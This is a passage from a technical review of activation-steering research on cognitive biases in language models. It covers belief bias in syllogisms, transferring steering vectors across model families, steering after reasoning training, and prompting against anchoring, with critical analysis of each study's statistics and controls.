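| Gemma-2-9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.7% | 77.8% | 14.4 | 12.9 | 0.3 |
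| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

Steering clearly improved accuracy and reduced bias in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, no tested value of α did better than no steering.

Valentino and colleagues chose α from values between −3 and 3 using the same test results they report, and they don't mention a validation set. With 2,400 arguments, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 0.8 points, so this choice can't explain Llama-3.1-8B's 6.8-point gain, but it could easily explain much of Gemma-2-2B's 0.9-point gain.

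They judged each setting by accuracy divided by content effect. When the content effect is small, slight changes in it alter this ratio greatly. At 90% accuracy, lowering the content effect from 2 points to 1 doubles the ratio. The entry *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) raised a similar objection to the competition's ranking, finding that it could unfairly penalise accurate systems with little bias when the test set was small.

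The ratio can rise even when the model becomes less accurate. With four examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B was 40.6% accurate without steering, worse than guessing between two answers. At the selected α, accuracy fell to 30.7%, but the content effect fell proportionally more, from 20.3 to 14.8, so the ratio rose slightly.

### Why does the best sign of α differ?

In two of the six models that responded to steering, the best α was negative, meaning that subtracting the vector worked better than adding it. This is unexpected because the vector points from wrong answers towards correct ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best α changed from −1.5 to 0.9 when Valentino and colleagues added examples to the prompt.

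They found that a negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α improved it on invalid ones, so the vector mostly moves the model between saying "valid" and saying "invalid". The best sign depends on whether the model rejects too many valid arguments or accepts too many invalid ones, and it may change with the prompt.

A vector made from correct and wrong answers can easily have this property, and its sign is hard to predict. Suppose a model answers "valid" to 90 of 100 valid arguments and 60 of 100 invalid ones, giving 130 correct answers and 70 wrong ones. Valid arguments make up 69% of the correct group and 14% of the wrong group, so the vector points towards activations that represent a valid argument. But the answer "valid" makes up 69% of the correct group and 86% of the wrong group, so the vector also points away from activations that represent saying "valid".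 Adding the vector could push the answer either way, depending on which part has more influence on the later layers.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found an extreme case of steering towards one answer. Their version of Llama-3.2-1B called every inference an entailment, even when the right answer was "contradiction". A vector built from the model's successes and failures appeared to fix this when they steered only problems whose answer was "contradiction". But when they applied it to 500 problems of the kind the model normally got right, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. Steering only the final answer token produced the full effect, while steering the reasoning before it had no effect.

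The vector changed the label without improving the reasoning. The study's text and table are inconsistent about which steering strengths work, so some of its details are unreliable, but the 298 false contradictions are hard to explain any other way. Yuan and Vlachos did not test Valentino's vectors, which come from models that use both labels. Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, so it can do more than swap one type of mistake for another, though correcting an overused label can also raise accuracy.

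### Conditional steering and K-CAST

If a negative α helps with valid arguments and a positive α helps with invalid ones, the natural next step is to choose the sign separately for each argument. Valentino and colleagues adapted an existing method, conditional activation steering (CAST), which compares the new activation with one average vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. They also introduced K-CAST, which uses individual examples instead of averages:

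1. Store the activation for every training argument, along with whether the argument is valid.
2. Compute the activation for the new argument and find the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Take a majority vote of their labels.
4. Subtract α times the steering vector if the vote is "valid", and add it if the vote is "invalid".

With k = 5, for example, three valid neighbours and two invalid ones would lead to subtraction. The table shows the results for the two models that did not respond to a fixed α.

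| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CAST | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | K-CAST | 85.3% | 5.2 |

Llama's gain of almost 15 points is the best result in the study, but most of it may come from the nearest-neighbour vote. The vote is a classifier trained on the correct answers, and the steering pushes the model towards the answer it picks. If the vote were right 93% of the time and the push always succeeded, the model would be 93% accurate without reasoning any better.

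Valentino and colleagues don't report the vote's accuracy, which is the most important missing comparison. The training and test arguments also come from the same small set of logical forms, so the vote could succeed by matching test arguments to training arguments of the same form. Holding out entire forms from training would test this.

### Effects on other tasks

Valentino and colleagues measured the side effects of steering three models with a fixed α, using perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text) and two other reasoning tests. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model can tell when a formally valid inference conflicts with the facts.

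| Model | Perplexity, English | Perplexity, Chinese | ProntoQA accuracy | Rulebreakers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +2.0% | +3.1% | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +8.6% | +12.3% | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0% | +3.6% | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

The paper describes the side effects on language modelling as minimal, which is fair for Llama and Qwen but understates them for Gemma. The reasoning results show little generalisation. The two gains on ProntoQA are small and start from near-chance accuracy, while Gemma lost 10 points. Accuracy on Rulebreakers didn't improve for any model.

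These tests did not include K-CAST. Its vote labels every prompt "valid" or "invalid", even a recipe or a poem, so K-CAST would steer every prompt unless a developer added a way to detect logic problems.

### Steering towards an abstract version of the argument

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started from the observation that believability can't mislead a model if the argument has no recognisable content. They paired each syllogism with an abstract version that used letters, such as "All X need Y". They then trained small neural networks called Abstractors, one for each of five or six middle layers, to predict the model's activation for the abstract version from its activation for the ordinary one.

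The model processes a new argument twice. On the first pass, the Abstractors use the last token's activation to compute a target t for each layer. On the second, the method blends the target into the activations:

h' = (1 − α)h + αt

The blend gets stronger over the course of the argument, up to a maximum α, usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The target depends on the argument, unlike a fixed steering vector.

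Maraia and colleagues report a bias-penalised accuracy, which is accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the difference in accuracy between arguments where belief and logic agree and arguments where they conflict. If the two groups are the same size and a model gets 95% of the first and 35% of the second right, its accuracy is 65% and its penalised score is 65 × (1 − 0.6), or 26. Raising the second group to 95% would increase accuracy by 30 points and the penalised score by 69.

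The table shows this score before and after steering. The Abstractors were trained only on English. The second column gives the average over French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, and the third gives the average over Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Model | English | Six widely used languages | Three lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 → 96.1 | 30.0 → 75.4 | 47.6 → 53.0 |
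| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 → 95.4 | 42.9 → 86.1 | 55.2 → 64.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 → 98.0 | 43.9 → 89.0 | 47.0 → 73.5 |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 → 97.6 | 49.2 → 86.1 | 50.4 → 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3 → 97.8 | 57.5 → 86.9 | 54.0 → 70.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 → 97.0 | 63.5 → 90.1 | 58.0 → 79.0 |

Mistral-7B's gain of almost 66 points is the largest. Its starting score of 30.2 means its accuracy was at most about 71%. Steering raised that to about 97%, so accuracy itself rose by at least 26 points. Maraia and colleagues chose α on English validation data and used the same value for the other languages, so the large gains in those languages are good evidence that the Abstractors learned more than English wording.

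But steering probably did more than remove the influence of belief. If that were its only effect, the unsteered models' accuracy on abstract arguments should be roughly the upper limit for the steered models' accuracy on ordinary ones. In English, all six steered models exceeded that limit. Unsteered Mistral-7B, for example, got only 85% of the abstract arguments right.

The extra accuracy most likely comes from the training labels. The Abstractors learned to move each activation towards an abstract argument of the same validity, chosen from those the model had judged correctly, and away from one of the opposite validity. To do this, they had to learn to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Maraia and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier could read validity from the English activations with about 95% accuracy. The activations evidently contained much of the information needed to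 judge validity, but the models didn't use it in their answers.

At the selected strengths, perplexity rose by no more than about 5%. But on a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy fell sharply on factual subjects as the steering strength α increased, and fell less on formal logic. Suppressing content will tend to reduce accuracy on questions that depend on it, so a developer would need to switch steering off for most questions.

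### From syllogisms to estimates

These experiments measure success much better than the anchoring work because they report accuracy as well as bias. Valentino and colleagues also label activations by whether the model answered correctly, whereas the CogBias labels come from the prompts. None of the three studies reports a random-direction control for its debiasing results, but random disturbance is unlikely to explain accuracy gains of 10 points or more.

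The same methods may not work as well on anchored estimates. A syllogism contains all the information needed to answer it, and the activations evidently encode most of the answer. To estimate the length of an obscure river, however, the model needs a fact that isn't in the question and that it may never have learned. Steering could weaken the anchor's effect, but it can't supply that fact.

Syllogisms also have very few possible structures. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on SemEval's English task by converting each argument to its logical form and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. A classifier can learn a similar mapping from a few thousand examples. K-CAST and the Abstractors may both benefit from this, but the estimates in anchoring tasks have no comparable table.

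Choosing the direction of steering is also harder for estimates than for judgments of validity. K-CAST only has to classify an argument as valid or invalid. Low and high anchors may need opposite corrections, so a method for estimates would have to detect which way the anchor had pulled the answer and by how much.

The Abstractor idea may be the easiest to adapt to anchoring. The target could be the activation for the same question without the anchor, rather than for an abstract argument, so the network would learn to undo the anchor's effect and keep the rest of the content. Training would need only pairs of anchored and unanchored prompts, not correct answers, so a gain on new questions would be harder to attribute to a classifier. But if an application can identify the irrelevant number, deleting it from the prompt would be simpler than steering.

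## Do the directions and the effects hold across model families?

A vector from one model family doesn't work directly in another, because each family has its own internal coordinates. Vectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 44–93% of their steering effect when researchers translated them between families, but nobody appears to have tried this with a cognitive-bias vector. Computing a new vector in each model with the same procedure works well in some models and hardly at all in others. Further training can also matter, since a method that strongly changed how often an ordinary Llama model gave biased answers had almost no effect on a closely related model trained to reason.

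### From Llama to Qwen in CogBias

Huang and colleagues applied probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B to the activations of Qwen2.5-72B, and vice versa. Both models' activations have 8,192 entries, so the probes needed no conversion. Accuracy averaged 49.7%, no better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that each model represents biases in its own way.

The paper's main text reports this figure next to the results for the redesigned prompts, but the detailed results are for the original design, in which only one prompt in each pair had a debiasing instruction. Each model's own probe detected that instruction with 100% accuracy at its best layer, so both models clearly encode whether it is there, but probes from the other model failed to detect it. Since the test gives a negative result even for a simple property that both models represent, we could learn very little from a negative result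 for biases.

Huang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the two models' steering vectors. It was 0.039 for Judgment, −0.003 for Information Processing, −0.001 for Social and 0.006 for Response, with an average of 0.010.

These values are close to what unrelated vectors would give. The squared entries of a unit vector with d entries add up to 1, so they average 1/d. The cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction behaves like one of those entries, so its typical size is √(1/d), which is 0.011 for d = 8,192. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.022 and 0.022. Only the Judgment value is outside this range.

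### Why a cosine near zero says little

Shuffling the 8,192 entries of Llama's hidden-state vectors, and rearranging the weights to match, would not change the model's answer to any prompt. The shuffled model would also represent everything in the same way, except that what was in entry 1 might now be in entry 5,000. Because of that reordering, a bias vector from the original would have a cosine near 0 with the corresponding vector in the copy, and the original's probes would fail on the copy.

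Llama and Qwen were trained separately from different random starting weights, so nothing makes the entries of a Llama vector correspond to those of a Qwen vector. We should expect a cosine near 0 between their bias directions even if the two models represent biases similarly. The result therefore doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the models encode biases in geometrically distinct ways, though they are right that a developer shouldn't use a Llama vector in Qwen.

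The angle between two directions inside a model can be compared across models, because shuffling or rotating the entries leaves it unchanged. Gupta and colleagues found that the cosine between the directions for two anchoring-like biases was positive in Gemma but negative in Llama. If these estimates are accurate, the two models' representations of these biases differ by more than a rotation. This is better evidence of a real difference between families than anything in the CogBias comparison.

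### Translating between two models

A fairer test first fits a map between the two activation spaces. The researcher runs models A and B on the same ordinary texts, saves the activations, and finds the matrix M and offset b that make this approximation as accurate as possible:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector v from model A then becomes Mv in model B. The offset drops out because steering adds a difference to an activation. A probe needs a different rule because its scores on model B's activations must match its scores on model A's.

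Suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the first entry is ten times as large. The activation (2, 3) in A is then (20, 3) in B, and the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives the activation in A a score of 5. To give the same score in B, the probe needs weights of (0.1, 1), since 0.1 × 20 + 3 = 5. Converting the probe like a steering vector would give it weights of (10, 1) and a score of 203, of which 200 comes from the first entry.

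Several studies have used such maps between models of different sizes in one family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and found them about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. They also transferred vectors that change the language of a response between two sizes of Gemma-2, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, mapped a vector from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one and used it to make the larger model talk about dogs. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar success in transferring vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter version, using a map fitted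 to the vectors that the models use to score output tokens.

Moving between model families is a harder test than staying within one, because models in the same family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Bello and colleagues state their hypothesis only for models that share both.

### Carrying vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this harder test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested two concepts, truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative reviews. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, without data for either concept.

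They compared each carried probe or vector with the target model's own. For probes, they compared how far each AUC was above chance (0.5). If the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.97 and the carried one 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of the AUC above chance. For mean-difference vectors, they compared the steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

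| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

So a fitted map makes transfer between families possible, at least for these concepts. On average, the transferred vectors kept 58% of the steering effect for truthfulness and 75% for sentiment. The conversion rule mattered a lot. Vectors from Gemma had almost no effect (between −13% and 7%) when Sadeghi and Becker converted them with the rule for probes, so adding an arbitrary vector isn't enough to produce these results.

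Probes seem to transfer better than steering vectors, but part of the gap comes from measuring the probes by AUC. The target models' own probes have AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and near that ceiling a probe can lose a lot of separation between the classes without losing much AUC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation directly, the transferred probes kept 65–79% of it and did better than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases, compared with 11 when measured by AUC. Some of the lost steering effect may also be due to the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variation in activations on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

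The results for Gemma are another reason to distrust cosines. Even after translation, the sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, but they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's vector, a mean difference, separates positive from negative reviews poorly (AUC 0.63), so most of its length probably has little to do with sentiment.

Large cosines can also be misleading. Sadeghi and Becker computed vectors from shuffled labels and translated them in the same way. For each pair and concept, 5% of these vectors had a cosine with the target's own vector above a cutoff, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.66. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so cosines that arise by chance can be larger than the random-vector formula predicts. The CogBias value of 0.039 for Judgment is therefore not convincing evidence of similarity.

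Susceptibility to anchors may be less consistent across model families than truthfulness or sentiment, which are broad concepts that every language model has to handle. A researcher could test this by mapping an anchoring vector from one family to another and comparing its effect with those of the target model's own vector and a random vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes another useful control, a map fitted to deliberately mismatched concepts. If the properly fitted map worked no better, the transfer wouldn't depend on a real correspondence between the models.

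### Do similar curves mean similar mechanisms?

A developer who has access to each model can apply the same method to each one instead of transferring vectors between them, provided the method produces a useful vector every time. Huang and colleagues argue that it does for bias, because the bias scores of Llama and Qwen respond similarly to steering, with a correlation of 0.621 across 248 pairs of scores. They take this as a sign of "shared functional organization".

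Any two quantities that fall as α rises will tend to be correlated. Suppose one model's bias scores at four values of α are 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and another's are 0.60, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.33. The correlation is 0.90, even though the first model's scores fall steadily while the second's drop and then level off.

The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.87 between α and the bias score. If each model's score had that correlation with α, and the scores were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at roughly 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.76. The observed correlation of 0.621 is lower, so it is not evidence that the models share anything beyond a downward trend. Random vectors also lowered the score in both models and would probably have produced similar curves.

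The p-value below 0.001 doesn't help, because it treats neighbouring points on one curve as independent observations.

Huang and colleagues also report correlations of about 0.40 to 0.59 between the two models' probe outputs as the models write answers, for every family except Response. Both models receive the same guidance, so if the calculation pools the two versions of that guidance, probes that detect only which version is present would produce a similar correlation.

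The same two models also differed in a related experiment. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict which ethical framework, such as duty or consequences, a model was using at each step of its reasoning. The probes worked best at layer 63 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 in Qwen2.5-72B. Steering strengthened the link between accuracy and sticking to one framework in Qwen but eliminated it in Llama.

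The results on other biases are mixed. Gupta and colleagues' learned directions beat random ones in all five models, but the share of answers they restored ranged from 7% to 20%. On belief bias, Valentino and colleagues found no useful fixed steering strength for two of their eight models, while Maraia and colleagues' method helped in all six of theirs. Side effects also vary between models, as Qwen's benchmark losses show.

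### Seven models and mental-health prompts

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, applied the same steering method to seven small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They wrote six versions of each of 653 messages about mild distress. In one base version, the user mentions feeling emotionally unsettled and not knowing how to interpret the feeling. The "documentation" version reads like a clinical note about a patient.

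They labelled each response by how far it went beyond the message, from restrained support to near-diagnosis. In Gemma-9B, the share of strongly interpretive responses rose from 35% for the base version to 96% for the documentation version. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since a clinician's note calls for more interpretation than a personal message does.

The models were steered by subtracting a vector based on the difference between restrained and interpretive responses. At moderate strength, this clearly reduced interpretation in several models, especially Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, without making many more responses disengaged. Other models were "comparatively resistant", and in several models the effect partly reversed at higher strengths.

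This is decent evidence that the same recipe can affect models unequally, but it doesn't show that the resistant models can't be steered. Each model answered only 50 prompts, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and some of the differences between models could be due to chance. The study also had no random-direction control.

The steering strengths may not have been comparable either. Bedoui and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 2 in every model, but activations differ in size between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, a single activation entry typically varies by about 0.1 within a class in Llama-3.1-8B and by 63 to 84 in Gemma-3-12B. If the steering vectors had length 1, an α of 2 could be a substantial push in the first model and negligible in the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama and Qwen encode biases differently, since they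 need different values of α, but a difference in activation size could also explain this. Sadeghi and Becker chose α to cause the same disturbance on neutral text in each model, which makes the comparison much fairer.

### Steering after reasoning training

Steering might work similarly in two models trained from the same base model, because they start with the same activation coordinates. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, ICML workshop, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both trained from Llama-3.1-8B. Meta trained the first to follow instructions. DeepSeek trained the second by distillation, on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

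Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 items covering 11 categories of bias, including base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and framing. Each item has a lure, a tempting answer that matches the bias. Without steering, Llama chose the lure on 33.2% of all items and R1-Distill on 25.5%. R1-Distill still often chose the lure on base-rate and conjunction items. The overall rates come from rescoring only the final answers, and they depend on the scoring method.

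They then steered the models with a direction from a linear probe, trained on activations from just before the model starts its answer. They added the same multiple of this direction throughout the response and tested three categories in which the models were vulnerable.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lure rate without steering, all 470 items | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| Range of lure rates under steering, three categories | 37.5 points (31% to 69%) | 5.0 points |
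| Pattern as α changes | Steady | No consistent order |

In Llama, the lure rate was 31% at α = +5 and 69% at α = −5, and none of the responses were incoherent. Adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, which a general disturbance wouldn't produce, so this is much better evidence of a meaningful bias direction than the CogBias results. These rates don't show how much steering reduced bias, because the unsteered rate of 33.2% covers all 11 categories, not just the three vulnerable ones. The unsteered rate for those three should be between 31% and 69%, since the rate changed steadily with α. A lower lure rate also doesn't guarantee more correct answers, so Liu and Sreedhar analyse accuracy separately.

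In R1-Distill, they tried steering at four layers, including the one where the probe was most accurate. The 5-point range is from layer 31, the last in the model. The published percentages fit a test of 80 items. If that was the test size, 5 points is four answers, which could easily be chance. The probe could still separate the biased and unbiased conditions, so this is another example where a probe can detect a property but steering with it doesn't control the answer.

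Steering may have failed on R1-Distill because the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a direction measured before the reasoning starts may not matter by the end. Liu and Sreedhar found that the directions separating the two conditions changed during the reasoning. The steering may also have been too weak. When they steered R1-Distill around its final answer instead, the lure rate again didn't change, but the intervention had barely affected the model's predictions.

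Steering along a probe direction could also be part of the problem. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean-difference vector at the same level of disturbance. Liu and Sreedhar say their results don't rule out steering that adapts its strength, acts on more layers, uses learned features or is nonlinear. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used vectors to control specific reasoning behaviours in the R1-Distill family, so reasoning-distilled models do respond to some steering.

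Qwen-3-8B has a switch that turns its reasoning on or off. Liu and Sreedhar found that directions measured before the answer in one mode didn't carry over to the other, even though both modes use the same weights. The modes' different prompt templates may explain this, in which case a change of prompt format can be enough to alter the relevant direction.

Further training can also change how biased a model is. In *OLMo-3-32B*, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the lure rate was 19.6% in the instruction-tuned version and 0.4% in the reasoning version, which leaves almost nothing for steering to correct. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite on a test of social bias. The probability of labelling someone a criminal was 0.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 58.6% in its reasoning-distilled version. For the corresponding Qwen models, it was 16.4% and 95.7%. These are probabilities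 for an answer option, so they may not match what the distilled models would say after reasoning. Still, a steering vector and strength chosen before such training may be badly wrong afterwards. Caution is also warranted because the anchoring circuits of base and instruction-tuned models overlap heavily but don't work equally well.

### How current are the models?

Most of the evidence on steering against cognitive biases comes from models that are old as of late 2026. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the largest models in these experiments, both date from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B is from July 2024 and its R1-Distill version is from January 2025. The newest model in the transfer experiments is Qwen3.5-9B, but Sadeghi and Becker tested it on truthfulness and sentiment, not on cognitive biases.

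Model size is another gap in the evidence, since none of the cognitive-bias steering studies described above tested a model like Kimi K2. This open model, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 14 times as many as Llama-3.3-70B. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2 has a residual stream, so the method can be applied, but the results could be quite different. For proprietary models such as Claude and GPT, only the developer can access the activations these experiments need.

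Newer models may also make different errors. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer while they role-played people with different profiles. On one set, people gave the tempting answer 41.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it 25.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave it, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it once in 2,400 responses across the tests. Turning off reasoning removed most of these errors in Claude Sonnet 5, which suggests the model was often imitating a person who makes mistakes rather than falling for the puzzle. A steering vector built from a 2024 model's mistakes might have little to correct in models like these.

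## Do prompts, longer reasoning or training reduce anchoring better?

Neither prompting nor longer reasoning reliably removes anchoring. Telling a model to ignore the anchor number or to think carefully usually changes little, and longer reasoning didn't help in the one study that measured how much reasoning the models did. A few prompts reduce anchoring on particular kinds of question. We don't know whether steering would do better, because nobody appears to have tested steering and prompting on the same anchoring questions.

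### Early tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) used questions from a prediction game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa will be next Sunday. Every prompt for that question includes last Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the anchored prompts add another person's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F.

Lou and Sun tried four prompting strategies on the 12 questions with predictions like these. One, chain-of-thought, asked the model to reason in writing before answering. The others asked it to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on its reasoning and correct it. The table shows a version of the anchoring index, which is the shift in the average answer divided by the gap between the two predictions, averaged over the 12 questions.

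| Strategy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

No strategy clearly helped, and the small increases for GPT-4o may be noise because there were only 12 questions. An informed person's prediction is evidence, so following it isn't necessarily a mistake. But a model that is told to ignore the prediction and still moves almost 90% of the way to it has failed to follow the instruction.

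Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better. On eight of the 12 questions, the predictions lay on either side of its unanchored answer, and its new answer was very close to the unanchored one. On the other four, both predictions were higher than the unanchored answer, and so was the new answer. In one case, the answer rose from 6 to 10.

GPT-4 may have just averaged the two numbers. The midpoint of 60 and 76 is 68, which is also last Sunday's temperature. On a question in the results that matches these figures, GPT-4 answered 68 with no prediction and 68.5 with both. Its answer without a prediction may therefore have been copied from last Sunday's temperature in the prompt. Lou and Sun didn't compare the answers with the real outcomes, so the method restored GPT-4's original answer but may not have made it more accurate. The method is also hard to use, because you need a rough idea of the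 answer to choose a second anchor on the opposite side of it.

Warning buyers about a high opening price partly offset its effect in price negotiations. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models bargain over 161 second-hand items and told the seller to open with a high price. They scored the buyer 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the highest price it should accept. With GPT-4 on both sides, the high opening price lowered the buyer's average score from 0.20 to −0.34, and warning the buyer about the tactic raised it to −0.21. The warning recovered 24% of the loss in GPT-4, 16% in GPT-4o, 30% in Llama 3 and 49% in Qwen2.5. Some of this recovery may reflect tougher bargaining rather than less anchoring, since a buyer who knows the opening price is inflated has good reason to offer less.

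### The CogBias debiasing prompts

Huang and colleagues added debiasing instructions to the prompts for all four CogBias families. Averaged over three models, accuracy fell by 4.4 points for Judgment and 1.1 for Information Processing, but rose by 5.9 for Social. In the Response family, position independence improved by 40.5 points.

The instruction may have had little to do with the seemingly impressive Response result, because the debiased prompt also changed the order of the options. In the printed example, "Get better" moves from first place to last. A model that chose "Get better" both times for its meaning would appear to have lost a preference for the first option. Testing the new order without the instruction would separate the two effects.

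The measure itself is also flawed. If p is the share of answers that pick the first option, then

position independence = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The unprompted models picked the first option 78.1% of the time, which gives a score of 0.44. A gain of 40.5 points would raise it to 0.84. A model choosing at random on these questions would pick the first option 36.8% of the time and score only 0.74. The debiased models therefore seem to score better than a model with no position preference.

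The Judgment average hides large differences between bias types. The table gives the five largest gains and the five largest losses in accuracy.

| Bias | Meaning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overrating one's influence on events | +7.7 |
| In-group bias | Favouring one's own group | +7.0 |
| Framing effect | Choosing differently when the wording changes | +6.6 |
| Risk compensation | Taking more risks when protected | +5.8 |
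| Fundamental attribution error | Blaming character rather than circumstances | +4.5 |
| Negativity bias | Giving bad news too much weight | −11.6 |
| Halo effect | Letting one good trait colour the rest | −13.4 |
| Mental accounting | Treating money differently by its label | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect | Selling winners and keeping losers | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Overvaluing immediate rewards | −21.0 |

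Anchoring isn't in either list, so its change must be somewhere between −11.6 and +4.5 points.

The instruction may have lowered accuracy without making the models more biased. Accuracy here means agreement with the model's own control answer, and the control prompts apparently didn't contain the instruction. Suppose a model answers 60% without an anecdote and 70% with one, and the instruction makes it more cautious, so that it answers 50% either way. The anecdote no longer has any effect, but 50% still differs from the control answer of 60%, so the measure shows no improvement.

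Huang and colleagues recommend prompts for Social and Response biases and steering for the other two families. Their advice for Judgment biases is based on a prompt test that can't distinguish bias from caution and on steering results that were no better than those from random directions.

### Does longer reasoning help?

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether bias falls as models reason for longer. The study used five items for each of six biases, all from Malberg30k, the dataset behind the CogBias Judgment family. Three reasoning models (from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families) each had a non-reasoning counterpart, and GPT-5.1 served as its own counterpart with reasoning switched off. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. The table shows the average number of tokens the models used.

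| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The limits had little effect on how much the models reasoned, so Kraishan analysed the number of tokens each model used. The bias score measures how far an answer shifts from the control answer in the direction expected of people, as a share of the answer scale. Anchoring averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale. It was positive in all seven models and was the only one of the six biases to run in the human direction. Framing ran the opposite way, so a correction designed for human-like framing could make these models more biased.

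Bias didn't reliably fall in any model as reasoning increased, and a separate test for anchoring found no trend either. Over all six biases, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher than their counterparts (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074), so a large general benefit from reasoning is unlikely on these items. The evidence on anchoring alone is weaker because it comes from five items. The results also don't cover reasoning beyond about 3,400 tokens.

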